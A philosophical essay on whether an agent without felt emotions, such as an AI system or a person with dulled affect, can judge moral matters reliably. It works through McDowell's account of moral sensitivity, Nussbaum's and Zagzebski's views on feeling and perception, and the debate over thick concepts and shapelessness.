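# Whether an agent without emotions can judge moral matters reliably

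## What is being asked, and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what emotions contribute to moral judgement. David Hume thought certain feelings were necessary to moral thought or virtue. Immanuel Kant treated feelings as distortions, or at best as after-effects of judgements that don't depend on them. In *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, Kauppinen (2022) presents these views as opposite ends of a debate that psychologists and neuroscientists have since joined. A narrower question within that debate is whether an agent that feels nothing could still reliably tell right from wrong. This question arises about people whose emotions have been dulled by illness or injury, about the imaginary observers in philosophical thought experiments and, more recently, about artificial systems that give moral verdicts on request.

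An invented case shows how feeling might contribute to moral judgment. Two friends visit a man recovering from bowel surgery. One jokes about the smell in the room, and the patient laughs. The other notices that the laugh came a little late and that he has pulled the sheet up to his chest. She sees that the joke has humiliated him and changes the subject. The first friend heard the same laugh and thinks the joke went well.

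What does the friend have that the visitor lacks, and would an observer without feelings lack it too? Perhaps she winced on the patient's behalf, and that drew her attention to the sheet. Or perhaps she has known him for twenty years, remembered how he hates anyone seeing him ill, and read the signs, wincing afterwards or not at all. If she noticed because she winced, an observer without feelings would be at a disadvantage. But if she noticed because she knew him well, such an observer could do the same with enough knowledge and good eyesight. Someone watching from the doorway could not tell which explanation was true.

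*Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner 2022) takes up a similar scene described by the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan have seats on a subway train, and a woman stands near them with two full shopping bags. John notices that she is there, but Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner argue that well-tuned attention explains several advantages that a person like Joan has. The fact that matters stands out to her (philosophers call this salience), she sees the situation as a moral one before applying any theory to it, and she makes fewer mistakes about who is suffering.

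Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts most of their view but objects that moral judgment takes more than noticing. The late laugh and the sheet are non-moral facts. An observer could attend to both and still need a way to get from them to "that was unkind", which Hutton thinks emotion provides. His argument shows that there is a further step, but it is less clear that the step requires a feeling, because an observer who already believes it unkind to humiliate a sick man can apply that belief. Hutton allows for this, and puts more weight on experiences that overturn a person's existing moral beliefs.

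The wince is an affective response, meaning an emotion or feeling directed at something. Kauppinen separates feelings about the thing being judged from feelings that happen to be present, such as a low mood, and only the former are responses to the joke. The friend's verdict is a moral judgement regardless of how she reached it. Moral perception is noticing what is morally important in a particular situation without working it out from a principle. Reliability means getting moral cases right, and not by luck, across the range an agent may meet, including unfamiliar ones. An observer who assumes that every patient feels humiliated will be right about this one, but only by luck.

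Moral judgements also differ in kind. The joke may have been unkind even though the visitor meant well and deserves little blame. A judge could be good at spotting unkindness but poor at assigning blame. Kauppinen suspects that emotions play different roles in different kinds of judgement, and tentatively suggests that they guide people better about goodness than about justice, which often requires balancing claims in a principled way.

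Reliable moral judgement requires accuracy, but not the motivation to act on what one judges. A visitor who sees that someone is being humiliated, and enjoys it, may judge the situation accurately but lack that motivation. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, argues that research on brain-injured patients tends to confuse what people judge with what they decide to do. Unless moral judgements always bring overriding motivation, bad conduct doesn't show what a person judged.

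For Aristotle and Mencius, a virtuous person feels the right way as well as doing the right thing, so by their definition an agent without emotions is not virtuous, however good its moral judgments are. P. F. Strawson tied the practice of holding people responsible to attitudes such as resentment, but an unfeeling adviser's advice could be sound whether or not it makes sense to resent the adviser. Consciousness is also distinct from emotion, since an agent might see colours and hear laughter but feel nothing about either.

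### Three claims of necessity

"Moral judgement needs emotion" can mean at least three things. The first, the constitutive claim, is that a moral judgement consists partly of an affective response, so it cannot exist without one. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a view of this sort. As Eggers reconstructs the argument, emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and the best explanation is that moral judgements consist of emotions. Eggers finds no compelling evidence for either premise and argues that the conclusion would not follow even if both were true.

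Defenders of the constitutive claim have a standard reply to apparent counterexamples. They can say that an unfeeling person who calls the joke unkind makes the judgement only in "inverted commas", meaning that he reports what other people would call it without endorsing the verdict himself. This reply may save the claim, but it leaves the claim with much less bearing on reliability, because a person who only reports what others would say can still be right about this joke and the next one. He runs into difficulty when he meets a case that others have not judged.

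The developmental claim is that an agent needs affective responses to acquire the ability to judge, though perhaps not to use it. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, defends a version of this claim for at least some kinds of morality, on which the response needed is empathy, or feeling what another person feels. Her opponent is again Prinz, who in *Against Empathy* (2011) denies that empathy is a precondition of moral judgement and emphasises anger, disgust, guilt and admiration instead. Borg explains why her claim is hard to test. An adult's unemotional judgement does not refute it, since the ability may work without empathy once acquired. Evidence that children regularly empathise when they judge would show only a correlation. A group of people who lacked empathy but had unimpaired moral understanding would refute the claim. Finding both impaired together would be less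 decisive, because an earlier defect might have caused both. Even if Borg's claim were refuted, the wider claim about affective responses could still be true, since people without empathy may have learned from anger or shame.

The remaining claim, the operational one, is that a judge needs affective responses while judging in order to notice or know what matters. Many virtue theorists hold a similar view. Roberts (2023), for example, describes emotions such as compassion and anger at injustice as the clearest of the perceptions that practical wisdom depends on.

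Eggers takes "necessary" in this debate to mean a psychological regularity with no known exceptions. On that reading, one good exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity. The table shows which exceptions would count against which claim.

| Imagined judge | Constitutive claim | Developmental claim | Operational claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never felt anything and judges well | False | False | False |
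| Lost all feeling in adulthood and still judges well | False | May be true | False |
| Has ordinary feelings but gets one case right while feeling nothing | False, unless a disposition to feel counts as a feeling | May be true | False of every case, may be true of hard ones |

"Judges well" has to mean judging well across a wide range of cases, or the table would prove too much. Borg points out that the developmental claim can also be read as a claim about the species, that human morality evolved out of the empathy of ape-like ancestors. A judge who had never felt anything would refute the claim about individuals but not the evolutionary one. Such a judge might also have learned everything from teachers who did have feelings.

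### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalists give feeling the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes four sentimentalist views, any of which could be true without the others: that sentiments explain people's moral thoughts, that moral judgements consist of sentiments or are about them, that moral facts depend on sentiments, and that sentiments give people moral justification or understanding. Hume began from sympathy, a mechanism that passes one person's feelings on to another. An onlooker who contemplates a character trait that tends to please the people around its owner feels a special kind of pleasure, and this pleasure marks the trait as a virtue. Uncorrected sympathy favours people close to us, so Hume's onlooker takes up a point of view that other people could share. A good deal of reasoning is also often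 needed first, to understand what is being judged, so even on Hume's account moral judgement involves much besides feeling.

Even if moral facts depend on human feelings, an agent without feelings may still be able to judge them. Suppose unkindness depends on human feelings as funniness does. Kauppinen remarks that a person with no sense of humour could learn from a book that the boxing match in Chaplin's *City Lights* is funny, although watching it and laughing gives more direct access. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes a version of the theory on which feelings detect something outside us, as the sensation of heat does, and we can then discover what that thing is. People who know what heat is can build thermometers, which feel nothing. Whether an unfeeling agent could detect unkindness in a similar way depends on whether unkind acts have anything in common that one could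 describe without already using words like "unkind".

Rationalists hold that moral judgements are beliefs and that people can reach them by reason. Eggers recalls that eighteenth-century rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Richard Price compared moral thinking to eyesight or arithmetic. A current defender, Joshua May, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises, thinks that most of the reasoning is fast and unconscious. People's verdicts shift with whether a harm was intentional and whether the agent used personal force, which suggests that they apply general principles, while unrelated emotions, such as disgust at a bad smell, have only minor effects. The entry replies that sentimentalists never relied on unrelated emotions. Their evidence is that people condemn the sort of thing that angers them anyway, which a rationalist has to call a coincidence. "Coincidence" seems too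 strong, since the same injury could prompt both the reasoned judgement and the anger.

Even if rationalism is true, an agent without emotions could still be a poor judge of moral matters. May himself allows that emotions help or hinder how people process information. A rationalist can accept that the friend's verdict was a belief she reached by inference, and also that without the wince she would never have looked at the sheet.

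### What counts as having no emotions

The answer depends partly on what an emotion is. According to feeling theories, an emotion is a felt state, perhaps the feeling of changes in one's own body, so an agent that feels nothing has no emotions. Appraisal theorists say that an emotion either is or results from an evaluation of how events bear on one's concerns. An agent might make such evaluations without feeling anything, and it would then be odd to say that it had no emotions at all.

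Perceptual theories, such as the one Döring defends in *Seeing What to Do* (2007), treat emotions as affective perceptions. On these theories, emotions represent the world as being a certain way, as sight does, and can justify a judgement without inference. An agent without emotions would therefore lack one form of access to value, though it might get the same information another way. Kauppinen reports the common objection that we can ask for someone's reasons for being angry but not for seeing a wall as white. Michael Brady concludes that emotions are stand-ins that direct attention to the features that actually justify a judgement. If he is right, anything that directed attention equally well could replace the emotion.

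An agent without emotions here means one that judges and acts but has no felt affective responses, though it may still appraise situations. This definition leaves open whether such an agent can judge moral matters reliably. People disagree about whether any actual agent fits this description.

In place of felt emotion, such an agent might have either a behavioural proxy or a functional emotion state. A behavioural proxy is a pattern of outward response that matches what a feeling agent would do. A visitor who has memorised the advice "stop joking when the patient covers himself" has a proxy for the friend's tact, but it will fail him with a patient who shows humiliation by joking back. A functional emotion state is an internal state that plays the role of an emotion, whether or not the agent feels it. Kauppinen describes that role in terms that theorists of most schools could accept: emotions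 ready an agent for a broad type of action when something specific changes, have some control over attention and motivation, and run partly independently of deliberation. For example, a state would qualify if it kept the patient's discomfort at the front of an agent's processing for the next ten minutes and made the agent drop three other jokes.

Vance and Werner draw a similar distinction within salience. A stimulus has functional salience when a perceiver's systems give it priority, which can happen without awareness, and phenomenal salience when it stands out in conscious experience. The parallel is imperfect, because conscious attention need not be emotional, but it shows how a perceiver can pick something out without consciously experiencing it as standing out. If functional states are enough for reliable judgement, then moral judgement could need the functions of emotions but not the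 feelings.

### How to mark the answers

There is no agreed set of correct answers for checking moral judgements. Error theorists, who think that nothing is really right or wrong, hold that every positive moral judgement is false, whoever makes it. Anyone comparing judges with and without emotions has to settle for a standard that both sides can accept, and every available standard has a flaw.

A test of reliability can use only clear cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for amusement. Almost nobody disputes the answers, so a judge can learn them by rote, and correct answers are little evidence of how it would judge less obvious cases. What seems clear has also changed over time; many educated people once considered slavery acceptable.

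Agreement with experts can be used to test reliability in harder cases. But Vance and Werner note that philosophers still dispute whether moral experts exist, whether anyone could identify them, and whether deferring to them would be acceptable. The experts on any panel will also have emotions. Kauppinen warns that innate emotional tendencies favour the in-group, and Prinz warns that the biases of empathy can make it harmful. If an agent without emotions disagrees with the panel, it may have missed something or avoided a bias the experts share, but both count as errors when reliability is measured by agreement.

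A third method needs no answer key. The tester changes something that ought not to matter and checks whether the verdict changes. This can catch the fault in Kauppinen's example, where someone thinks Jennifer is a bad person only because an experimenter has primed him to feel disgust at the thought of her. He would think so whatever she was like, so the process behind his belief is "off-track", unconnected with the facts about her. But a judge who condemns everybody would also pass this test, so passing does not show that the verdicts are correct. People also disagree about what ought not to matter. In the Switch case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. In the Footbridge case, he can save the five only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people permit the first and forbid the second. A utilitarian, who counts only the good and harm that result,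 may call this inconsistent because the outcome is the same, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a mere means sees two different acts.

Whatever the standard, a judge's score depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose a judge without emotions gets 95 of 100 familiar cases right and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones, where each case has two possible answers. The expected score is 91.5 per cent on a test with nine familiar cases for every unfamiliar one, but 77.5 per cent on an even mix. If the judge either knows the answer or tosses a coin, 95 right answers correspond to knowing about 90 and guessing 10, and 60 right answers to knowing only about 20 and guessing 80. Because the definition of reliability excludes luck, this judge is reliable on familiar cases but far from reliable on unfamiliar ones. To test whether the lack of emotion explains the difference, one would need the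 scores of judges with ordinary emotions on the same 100 unfamiliar cases. If they also got about 60 right, the lack of emotion would not explain the low score.

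## The argument that good moral perception needs trained feelings

Philosophers who expect an unfeeling judge to do badly on unfamiliar cases mostly draw on Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a person can feel too much or too little anger, fear, confidence or pity, and that the virtuous person feels each at the right time, towards the right people, for the right reason and to the right degree. Aristotle thought that people acquire these dispositions through habituation, much as they learn a craft by repeated practice, and that nobody is born with them or gets them from lectures. A child whose parents make her share her food does it grudgingly at first, but if the training works, she later minds when somebody goes without. She then has a trained emotional constitution, meaning a settled set of dispositions to feel the fitting emotion to the fitting degree.

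The philosopher Ronald de Sousa describes this training in more detail, and Mackenzie adopts his account in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*. In his account, children learn each emotion from "paradigm scenarios", typical situations paired with the responses that count as normal in them. For example, a boy whose dog has died hears adults call what he feels grief. He learns that a death warrants grief but a lost pencil doesn't, and he sees what grieving people do. Later experience adds to these scenarios, so an adult may respond fittingly to an insult without being able to say how she learned to.

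Aristotle writes that people who don't get angry when they should seem foolish, and that they seem not to notice things or be pained by them. (The Greek verb for "notice" can also mean "feel".) Elsewhere he writes that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do, though not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The first remark suggests that an agent without emotions would miss a good deal, such as insults, but the second suggests that it would be free of something that distorts practical judgement.

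### McDowell's kind person

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gave the Aristotelian view its best-known modern form. He begins with kindness, because few people will deny that it is a virtue. A kind person behaves kindly whenever the situation calls for it. A lioness also defends her cubs dependably, but she acts from instinct. The kind person's reason for acting is that the situation requires it, and she can't act for that reason unless she is aware of the requirement each time. So she has what McDowell calls a "reliable sensitivity" to this sort of requirement. This sensitivity gives her knowledge about the situation in front of her, so McDowell calls it a sort of perceptual capacity. She only has to see an act, such as visiting a sick friend, as the thing to do, even if she lacks the concept of kindness.

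The requirement also has to be her whole reason. If she visits for the sake of her reputation, the visit is not an act of kindness. McDowell concludes that kindness is the sensitivity itself, with no separate motive added. His kind person gets things right by definition, so he has described a reliable judge but not yet explained how someone becomes one. He adds in a note that some situations may have no single right answer, but that where there is one, a virtuous person should be able to tell what it is.

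Kindness in this sense requires more than attention to other people's feelings. Suppose a teacher knows that a low mark will upset one pupil, but that raising it would deprive another pupil of a prize she has earned. The first pupil's distress is real, but the second pupil's right to the prize is what matters morally. A teacher who responds only to distress will get this wrong, so a kind teacher must also recognise rights and be able to tell when they are what counts. Since any two kinds of consideration can arise in the same situation, McDowell infers that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. On his view, "kindness" and "fairness" name different exercises of a single sensitivity.

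If McDowell is right, a lack of feeling could impair moral judgment well beyond matters of kindness. An agent that missed people's distress would also misjudge questions of fairness in which the distress ought to count. Kauppinen, by contrast, tentatively suggests that emotions guide people better about goodness than about justice, which would leave an unfeeling agent a fairly good judge of justice. But McDowell argues only that nobody has a virtue *fully* without the others. A judge can be right about promises nearly all the time and still be poor at noticing hurt feelings. Since reliability comes in degrees, that judge is more reliable than one who is poor at both.

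McDowell holds that a requirement of virtue *silences* competing considerations rather than outweighing them. If courage requires a soldier to stay and hold a bridge, the danger gives her no reason at all to leave. The size of the risk does count earlier, when she is taking in whether the situation requires her to stay. Silencing allows McDowell to keep Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one, who does the right thing after overcoming a wish to do otherwise. It also lets him explain why some people see what they should do and don't do it. Desire has clouded their view, so they haven't quite seen what the virtuous person sees.

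Silencing seems to matter more for virtue than for reliability. A soldier who stays at her post while longing to leave has still judged correctly that she should stay. Wojtanowska (2016), in *John McDowell's theory of moral sensibility*, mentions more ordinary cases, such as offering an elderly person a seat on a bus or keeping a secret. People often do these things with some irritation or reluctance while knowing that they should, and others tend to give them credit for the effort.

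McDowell's case against rules is more threatening to an agent without feelings, since such an agent would most obviously rely on rules. His thesis of uncodifiability is that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a set of general principles. He therefore rejects the idea that a kind person reaches her judgements by deduction, from a principle she knows and the observation that the present case falls under it. However subtle a code of principles is, its own author will find cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never captured what she thought.

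McDowell argues that someone who can't state her moral principle need not be making up her answers as she goes along. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were consistent with both understanding and misunderstanding the instruction. Supposing that he had the rule in his head explains nothing, because the only evidence for it was those same correct answers. McDowell thinks we are right to trust people to add 2, but he thinks our trust relies on a background of shared human responses, including what the philosopher Stanley Cavell called shared "routes of interest and feeling". If even arithmetic depends on that background, a moral judgement is not irrational merely because it does too.

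McDowell describes moral teaching as giving a few examples, with some talk about why this was the thing to do, after which pupils go on to new cases by themselves. Wojtanowska objects that parents state general rules all the time, such as that it is wrong to push other children. McDowell can accept this, since he agrees with Aristotle that generalisations about conduct hold for the most part. A child who has learned the rule about pushing still has to see that she should push her brother out of the way of a bicycle.

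How does a good judge get from the facts of a situation to what she should do? McDowell's example is of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend. We can suppose that he cares about his friends' welfare and is aware that this friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. McDowell calls this part of the explanation the core explanation. It makes sense of what the man did, but it would fit equally well if he had gone while believing that he ought to be somewhere else. Suppose he had promised to drive his aunt home from the party and nobody else could do it. He might still have gone to his friend for the same reasons, and he might have been wrong to go. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, gives a starker example. A driver who stops to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank acts well if he is on his way home from work, but badly if he has a seriously injured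 friend in the back seat.

The core explanation doesn't tell us why this concern, rather than another, moved the man. McDowell adds an earlier stage to explain this. The man takes in all the facts that might give him a reason to act, such as his friend's trouble, his promises and the pleasure he would have at the party. He sees them in light of his whole conception of how to live, and one of them stands out. That fact then engages the matching concern, and he goes to his friend. No fixed ranking of concerns could replace this earlier stage, because a ranking would be a code.

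McDowell means something more demanding by salience than Vance and Werner do. For McDowell, a man who sees his friend's trouble as salient sees it as a reason that silences all other reasons. A gossip might give the trouble his full attention without seeing it that way.

### Where feeling comes in

Nothing in this argument requires the judge to feel anything, and Wojtanowska thinks McDowell rules out any such requirement. On her reading, what he calls sensitivity is a capacity to recognise values and requirements, not a way of feeling, and a rational person can act on what they recognise without emotion. She finds this surprising in a follower of Aristotle and attributes it to Kant's influence.

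Near the end of his paper, McDowell imagines an opponent who says that people see certain facts as salient only because they can come to care about certain things, and ultimately because of their emotional and appetitive make-up. The opponent concludes that seeing a fact as salient is not a way of knowing anything. McDowell resists this conclusion but doesn't dispute that salience depends on our make-up. He also describes a conception of how to live as an "orectic" state, one that belongs to the same family as desire. So his good judge has to care, but caring in this sense may be no more than a standing disposition to pursue something. A man could be set on his friends' welfare, and go to them whenever they were in trouble, without feeling anything. A further premise is needed to show that he would judge badly.

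In *The Discernment of Perception* (1985), an essay on Aristotle, Martha Nussbaum argues that a fitting emotional response is part of seeing a situation correctly, and not just a result of seeing it. Someone who grasps intellectually that a loved one has died, but feels no grief, has not fully taken in what has happened. In *Upheavals of Thought*, she later defended a general view of emotions as intelligent, so that no account of ethical judgement can treat them as peripheral. The essay gives the stronger argument that moral perception needs feelings, because something other than grief might contain the same intelligence, but nothing can replace grief if it is part of seeing the loss.

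Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, reaches a similar view by considering a problem in McDowell. Two people know that a co-worker's child is gravely ill, but only one responds with compassion. McDowell would say that the compassionate one sees the illness as salient. Zagzebski replies that if this means only that her thought of it is more vivid, anyone who doubts that a thought can move a person to act will also doubt that a vivid thought can. If it means that she feels the force of the fact, the two people seem to know the same thing and merely react differently. Zagzebski's solution is that perceiving a salience is not a purely cognitive state.

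Zagzebski explains how a perception could be partly a feeling by comparing the words "nauseating" and "rude". Anything that makes you feel sick is nauseating to you, but a remark can offend you without being rude, so rudeness must involve more than the offence. Zagzebski also denies that a rude remark is just one that shows disrespect and causes offence, because this definition treats the offence as a mere effect. A person who hears a remark as rude is offended *at* it, and no purely descriptive account captures what she is offended at. Zagzebski calls "rude", "pitiful" and "contemptible" thick affective concepts, meaning that each combines description and feeling inseparably, so that seeing someone as pitiful already involves pitying him.

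Zagzebski nevertheless allows for judgements without feeling. A driver who cannot see a stop sign's colour in the dark can still tell from its shape that it is red, and a person can likewise judge that someone is pitiful without pitying him at the time. She calls this "thinning", and thinks people could hardly discuss strangers, the dead or imaginary cases without it. Judgements that use only words such as "right" and "ought" are thinner still. But she insists that nobody understands "pitiful" without having felt pity, and suspects that using the word requires at least a faint memory of the feeling. Her theory therefore supports the developmental claim, that an agent needs feelings to acquire the ability to judge, better than it supports the operational claim.

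Iris Murdoch, whom McDowell cites on how selfish fantasy distorts our vision, was more interested in how people come to see better. In *The Idea of Perfection* she describes a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though she always behaves beautifully towards her. Then M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, gay and youthful. Murdoch supposes that D may be dead by now, so that the change must be in M and not in D's behaviour. Murdoch describes the attention M learns to give as just and loving.

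M behaves the same before and after, so nobody could have learned from her manners that her judgement had improved. The improvement may not have needed a feeling. Jealousy had caused much of her earlier misjudgement, and an observer who had never been jealous would have had less to correct. Love makes M look again when nothing obliges her to, but a habit of rechecking one's verdicts might do the same. Love can also mislead. Murdoch grants that some people would say M is deluding herself, but stipulates that in her example M is not.

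Rosalind Hursthouse argues from the damage that bad training does, and her main example in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) is racism. The children of racists learn whom to fear, despise and distrust. These emotions involve ideas about what is good and bad, which the children also absorb. Those who reject the ideas as adults may still feel the emotions. For example, a shopkeeper raised this way might feel uneasy when a customer from the despised group comes in, look at her hand as it goes into her bag, and so miss the man by the door who is pocketing a watch. Mackenzie notes that jealousy similarly leads a man to attach importance to a phone call or a new piece of clothing that he would otherwise have ignored.

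Emotions affect what people find salient, so it matters how parents train those emotions. But the shopkeeper would have been a better judge with no feelings about the customer at all. The harm of bad training shows that people with emotions need good training, though an agent without emotions might not need any.

### The argument in steps

These philosophers did not write a joint argument, but their claims fit together into one:

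1. To judge reliably, an agent must see which fact about a situation matters for what to do, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.
2. No set of rules written in advance will pick out that fact in every case.
3. So the agent needs a sensitivity to particular cases that goes beyond applying rules.
4. Seeing a fact as the one that matters consists partly of a fitting affective response to it.
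5. Only a trained emotional constitution makes an agent's affective responses dependably fitting.
6. So an agent without a trained emotional constitution cannot judge reliably, and neither can an agent with no feelings.

The first premise follows from what reliability means, since any fair sample of unfamiliar cases will include some like the party and the aunt.

Wallace's criticism bears on premise 2. He thinks McDowell's attack on mechanical rules is aimed at a caricature, since sophisticated defenders of principles don't believe people can apply them mechanically. Kant's categorical imperative, for example, is a test of an agent's maxim, roughly the policy behind her action, and identifying the maxim takes judgement. If the test requires her to be helpful, she still needs perception and imagination to work out what would be helpful. Wallace adds that a principle need not be a complete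 guide to life. He agrees that probably no principle could determine which life is worth leading, but principles might still limit how a person treats others. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, for example, she must be able to justify her action to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. Wallace finds nothing in McDowell to show that such limits cannot be stated.

McDowell says in a note that any universal formula will contain terms that give rise to hard cases of their own, which is the beginning of a reply. "Reasonably" is such a term. To decide whether the aunt could reasonably reject being left at the party, the man has to consider how badly his friend needs him and how much his promise matters, which he was already trying to decide before he turned to Scanlon's formula. Wallace's position is closer to this than his criticism suggests, because he accepts that people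 who apply principles need refined judgement about cases. He and McDowell disagree about how much a principle can settle before that judgement is needed. On either view, an agent without feelings would still need some discernment about cases.

Wallace compares this discernment to that of a wine connoisseur, who has no formula for good wine but can say what is good about a particular bottle. He prefers this comparison to the idea that a virtuous person just sees the right answer and can say nothing in its defence. We expect the driver in the snow to be able to explain why an injured passenger makes a difference.

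Step 3 does not by itself show that moral discernment requires feeling, because an ability that cannot be reduced to rules need not be emotional. People recognise faces without being able to give rules for it, and recognising a face does not consist of feeling something about it. Moral discernment may differ because it tells people what to do as well as what is there. But that difference would have to come from premise 4, on which most of the argument depends.

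One objection to premise 4 is that trained feeling may be only the means by which humans achieve moral sensitivity, not part of the sensitivity itself. A blind woman can learn by touch what a sighted man learns by looking, such as where a chair is. Similarly, compassion may get people, who have limited attention and many concerns of their own, to look properly at a stranger in trouble. An agent that already looked properly at everyone would not need compassion for that purpose.

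Nussbaum would answer that feeling the loss is part of perceiving it. If the man who does not grieve for his brother rings his brother's number to ask about the weekend, he has plainly failed to take in the death. But if he comforts the widow, speaks well at the funeral, and says truly that the family has lost the person who held it together, it is hard to name a fact he has missed. Nussbaum can say that he still doesn't *fully* see the loss, and as an account of what it is to be human she may be right. But the missing part affects his reliability only if it leads him to wrong verdicts. We have to look at cases to find out whether it does, because her description of perception can't settle that question.

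Zagzebski's theory supports a different answer, that an agent that has never felt pity doesn't know what it is looking for. Someone who has never seen red can learn that stop signs are red and spot them by their shape, but this won't help him when a workman waves a red flag. Similarly, if rudeness and pitifulness have no dependable outward sign, an agent that has never felt offence or pity will be right about standard cases but won't know how to judge new ones. Zagzebski allows that an amoral person who never learned concepts like "pitiful" may still know when to apply the thinnest ones, such as "right", although one may doubt that he really understands them.

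Cases where someone feels rightly while believing wrongly also support premise 4. Mackenzie mentions Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel believes he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it because Jim is his friend. She follows the philosopher Karen Jones in thinking that an emotion at odds with a person's considered judgement can alert that person to reasons they have not been able to put into words. A boy with Huck's beliefs and no feelings would presumably have handed Jim over. Mackenzie also recognises the opposite case, in which a person sincerely rejects racism but still has racist reactions. Together, these cases suggest that having both feelings and beliefs is useful because each can expose errors in the other. An agent without feelings would lack one of these checks and would need another in its place, perhaps a second line of reasoning or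 another person's opinion.

Premise 5 is plausible for human beings, whose emotions often go wrong without training and can still go wrong after it. Besides the bias towards people close to us, Mackenzie reports a result, cited by the psychologist David Pizarro, that finding a dime is enough to make people more willing to help others. Zagzebski's envious employee feels the full force of the fact that a co-worker earns more than he does. Training is supposed to remove such faults, which raises the question of how anyone could tell whether it had worked.

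An Aristotelian will say that the training of feelings has succeeded when a person feels and judges as the virtuous person does. The argument then looks circular. On Wallace's connoisseur model, a good wine simply is one that connoisseurs agree in finding reasons to approve of, and a right action is one that the person of practical wisdom would choose. If the virtuous person is someone with well-trained feelings, and correct judgements are the ones she makes, then correct judgement goes with well-trained feelings by definition. A community of racists could defend its elders' judgements in the same way. Mackenzie quotes a complaint by the philosopher Daniel Jacobson against another theory that also applies here. He objects that, on that theory, moral knowledge turns out to be the habit of seeing things as others see them "in your parish".

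McDowell answers that nobody can justify a practice, whether arithmetic or ethics, from a standpoint outside all practices. He may be right, but he grants that mathematics has no hard cases, by which he means disagreements that argument can't resolve. Such disagreements are common in ethics. Wallace thinks connoisseurs can credibly claim to see something only while they largely agree, and that people in modern societies don't agree enough about what virtue requires. McDowell could allow each community its own connoisseurs, but Wallace says their virtue would then have no more claim on outsiders than a taste for twelve-tone music.

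A more modest reply is to start from verdicts that all sides accept, as McDowell does with kindness, and ask what sort of person gets them right. This breaks the circle, but it makes the need for trained feelings a claim that evidence could refute. Even if the circle were unavoidable, it would not rule out an unfeeling judge. If a right verdict is the one a virtuous person would give, an agent that is not virtuous can still give it. Someone who has never tasted wine can pick out the bottles that connoisseurs will praise, provided those bottles share some other feature he can detect.

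## Whether the pattern can be learned without sharing the feelings

An unfeeling judge could match the verdicts of people with well-trained feelings if the acts those people call kind or cruel share some feature that the judge can detect. McDowell argues that they may share no such feature. If he is right, the judge could learn every verdict people have reached so far and still get the next case wrong.

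The argument comes from Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. His first 500 numbers fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Watching him for longer would not have settled which rule he was following, since he could have diverged at 2000 instead. Teachers still rightly expect 1002, and McDowell explains this by people's shared background of responses.

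He takes the idea from Stanley Cavell, who was writing about words. A child hears "rebuke" or "forgiveness" in a few settings, and people then expect her to use the word in new ones. Cavell says that "nothing insures that this projection will take place", and certainly not a book of rules. He thinks people mostly extend words to new settings in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous and which things are similar. Cavell found this terrifying because so little seems to hold our language together.

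Feeling is only one item on Cavell's list. He is also explaining why people agree, which is different from showing that nobody else could predict what they will say. A man may know which noises will frighten his dog without being afraid of them himself. If thunder, fireworks and slammed doors frighten it, he can expect that a dropped saucepan will too, because all these noises are loud and sudden. If they had nothing in common except that they frightened the dog, he would have to wait to see how it reacted to each new noise.

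A pocket calculator also continues the series from 1000 to 1002, though it shares nothing on Cavell's list. McDowell can accept this, because he allows that knowledge of a physical mechanism may justify confidence about what it will do next. But people built the calculator to follow a rule they could state, and McDowell denies that anyone can state such a rule for kindness.

### Thick concepts and the outsider

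Words such as "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish" express what Bernard Williams named thick concepts, which combine evaluation with non-evaluative description. "Good" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which evaluate but describe very little. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) gives the example that if someone tells you a woman called Maddy is bad, you learn that they disapprove of her, but if they tell you she is wicked, you also get some idea of how she treats people.

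In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share the outlook behind it. Could the outsider learn to use the community's word just by noting the non-evaluative features of the things it covers? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument in steps, which run roughly like this for the word "cruel":

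1. If some non-evaluative description fitted exactly the acts that are cruel, an outsider could master the word by learning that description, without understanding what insiders think is bad about those acts.
2. No outsider could master the word in that way.
3. So no non-evaluative description fits exactly those acts.

Mastering a word here means applying it correctly to new cases and recognising one's own mistakes with it.

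The conclusion is close to what philosophers call the shapelessness thesis, that the things an evaluative word covers share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two examples from supporters of the thesis. Margaret Little points out that it might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to forget to invite someone to a party, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. She thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty. Kirchin's example is a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and sharing it might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such reversals could go on indefinitely.

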